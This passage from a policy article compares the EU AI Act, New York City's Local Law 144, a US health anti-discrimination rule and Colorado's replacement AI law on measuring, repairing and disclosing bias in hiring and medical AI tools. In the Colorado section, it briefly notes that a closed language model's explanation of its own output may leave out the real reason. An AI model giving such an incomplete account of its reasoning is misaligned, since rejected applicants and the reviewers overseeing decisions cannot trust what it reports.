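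The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets evaluators demand a model's weights, its source code, access to the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with it. The Commission can ask for all the access the developer's employees have, and can make the developer turn off logs of the evaluators' activity. With this access, evaluators could try Karvonen and Marks's repair on a closed model.

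But the AI Office would check whether the developer meets its own duties, which don't include a general duty to prevent discrimination in another company's hiring tool. Widespread racial bias might qualify as a systemic risk, because the Act's definition covers serious effects on fundamental rights. A software company that builds on a model can complain to the Commission that the developer has broken the rules, for example by withholding documentation. A complaint based only on the model favouring some applicants would be harder to make.

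If one company makes both the model and the hiring tool, the AI Office supervises both and can order the company to make the tool comply. If a software company builds the tool on someone else's model, a national authority supervises the tool and the Commission supervises the model. The national authority can ask the AI Office to obtain information about the model, but its orders to fix the tool go to the software company, which may not have the model's weights.

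National equality bodies, which enforce discrimination law, can get documents about a high-risk system through the national authority. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether someone has broken the law, the equality bodies can ask the authority to organise tests of the system. They have no general right to examine the model themselves.

Outside evaluators depend mainly on the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers who sign it commit to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time for models with systemic risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and that the code doesn't specify what access any of these involves. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological and similar weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful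 manipulation. They must also consider other risks to fundamental rights, but an evaluator could follow the code closely without testing hiring decisions.

### New York City: publish the numbers

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool in advance.

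The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

In Karvonen and Marks's tests, the résumés differed only in names and pronouns, yet Gemma-3 12B selected 59% of Black applicants and 48% of white applicants before the repair. The selection rate for white applicants was 0.81 times the rate for Black applicants, just above the 0.8 threshold that US regulators adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for hiring discrimination.

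Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be violating other discrimination laws. The audit also normally uses data from real applicants, whose qualifications differ, so the ratio alone can't show whether the model is biased.

The auditor needs only the tool's results and the applicants' demographic data. The law gives neither the auditor nor the employer a right to examine the model, and it doesn't require anyone to fix it.

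### US hospitals: make reasonable efforts

The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule in 2024, 45 CFR 92.210, that forbids hospitals and other organisations receiving federal health funding to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools", which include AI systems. As adopted, the rule also requires them, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts both to identify tools that use inputs measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

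Under this wording, a hospital could argue that the two specific duties don't apply to the effusion classifier, because its input is an X-ray with no field for race or sex. But probes can recover both attributes from chest X-ray embeddings. Although the general ban on discrimination would still cover the classifier, a hospital that searched only for tools with a "race" field would overlook it.

The rule doesn't prescribe a test or set a maximum gap between groups. A hospital with a closed encoder could reweight the head, have a doctor check more of the results or stop using the tool. Setting a separate threshold for each race would make race an input, so the hospital would have to show that it was managing the risks of using race. The rule doesn't entitle the hospital to the encoder's weights, and it binds the developer only if the developer also receives federal health funding.

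### Colorado: tell people, and share the blame

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it included yearly impact assessments. It never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026, and the governor signed a replacement on May 14.

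The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The new law requires disclosure instead of bias testing or repair. Developers must tell deployers the tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and notify them of updates likely to affect its results. An employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain the tool's role. The rejected applicant can request a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

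The reviewer must have access to the main factors behind the tool's output, but the developer doesn't have to disclose weights or source code. With a closed language model, the reviewer might have little more than the model's own explanation, which may leave out the real reason.

When someone sues under the state's existing discrimination laws, the law requires the court to divide fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. But the developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised, configured or contracted for. If a general chatbot's terms of use forbid hiring decisions and an employer uses it for them anyway, the employer will probably bear the liability alone. The EU's exception for chatbot providers has much the same effect.

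Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules, and penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time job.

Most of the law doesn't apply to the hospital. The law exempts medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees, and it exempts health organisations covered by federal privacy law except in their decisions about employment. A hospital in Colorado only has to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, unless it uses them to decide who gets financial assistance.

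| Rule | Measure bias? | Repair it? | Disclose? | Right to model access? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes, by appropriate measures, or withdraw the system | Results for specific groups, where appropriate | Regulators; providers get what their supplier agreement specifies | December 2027 for hiring, August 2028 for devices |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No general duty | No general duty | Documentation for companies that build on the model | The Commission and experts it appoints | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
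| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, every year | No | Summary of results and notice to applicants | None | Enforced from July 2023 |
| US health rule | No set test | Reasonable efforts to reduce risk | No | None | May 2025 for the specific duties |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No | No | Notices, explanations and developer documentation | None | January 2027 |

### Four ways to close the gap

Customers could try to close the gap by contract. The device maker might require the encoder's developer to fix any difference in true positive rates above 0.10 within 90 days of a report. In the EU, this requirement could go into the written agreement that Article 25 requires.

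The device maker would need enough bargaining power to get such a clause, and enough patients to enforce it. The hospital in the earlier example had too few ill patients to prove that its gap exceeded 0.10. Pooling results across several hospitals would help with both problems. The clause would also have to stop the developer from narrowing the gap by making the model worse for the group it serves better.

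Legislators could instead give accredited auditors some of the access that the Commission has. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments start by requiring audits for the AI they buy, with especially strict requirements in areas such as health. Their proposal is about safety and security audits, but a public hospital system could add tests for bias.

Developers can object that each additional auditor increases the risk of a leak. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators who work with several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, though they think companies can manage such risks. A bigger weakness of mandatory access is that an audit doesn't repair the model, so a regulator would also need the power to order the developer to repair it.

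Making developers more liable would give them a financial reason to fix bias without waiting for an order. This makes sense when the fault is in the weights, which only the developer can fix. But a developer doesn't control everything that affects the result. A racial gap in hiring can depend on what the employer puts in the prompt, and a gap at a hospital might come from the hospital's own labels. A court would have to decide who caused the bias, and the person suing rarely has the access needed to prove it. Developers might also respond by forbidding more uses in their terms, which under Colorado's law would move the liability back to the employer.

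The most drastic option is to ban the use of a model for decisions about health care or jobs if its users can't repair it. No device maker or employer would then be responsible for a fault that only another company could fix. But a ban could deprive patients of a more accurate closed model, and the model that replaced it might be no fairer, since researchers have found similar gaps in open chest X-ray models. Many hospitals also lack the data or staff to retrain a backbone even when they have its weights.

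"Can't repair" would also be hard to define, because users can sometimes remove much of a bias from frozen features. A narrower rule could set a minimum performance standard for every group and prohibit any model, open or closed, that fails it. The device maker could then keep a closed encoder as long as the finished product met the standard, but would have to replace the encoder if neither company could make the product meet it.
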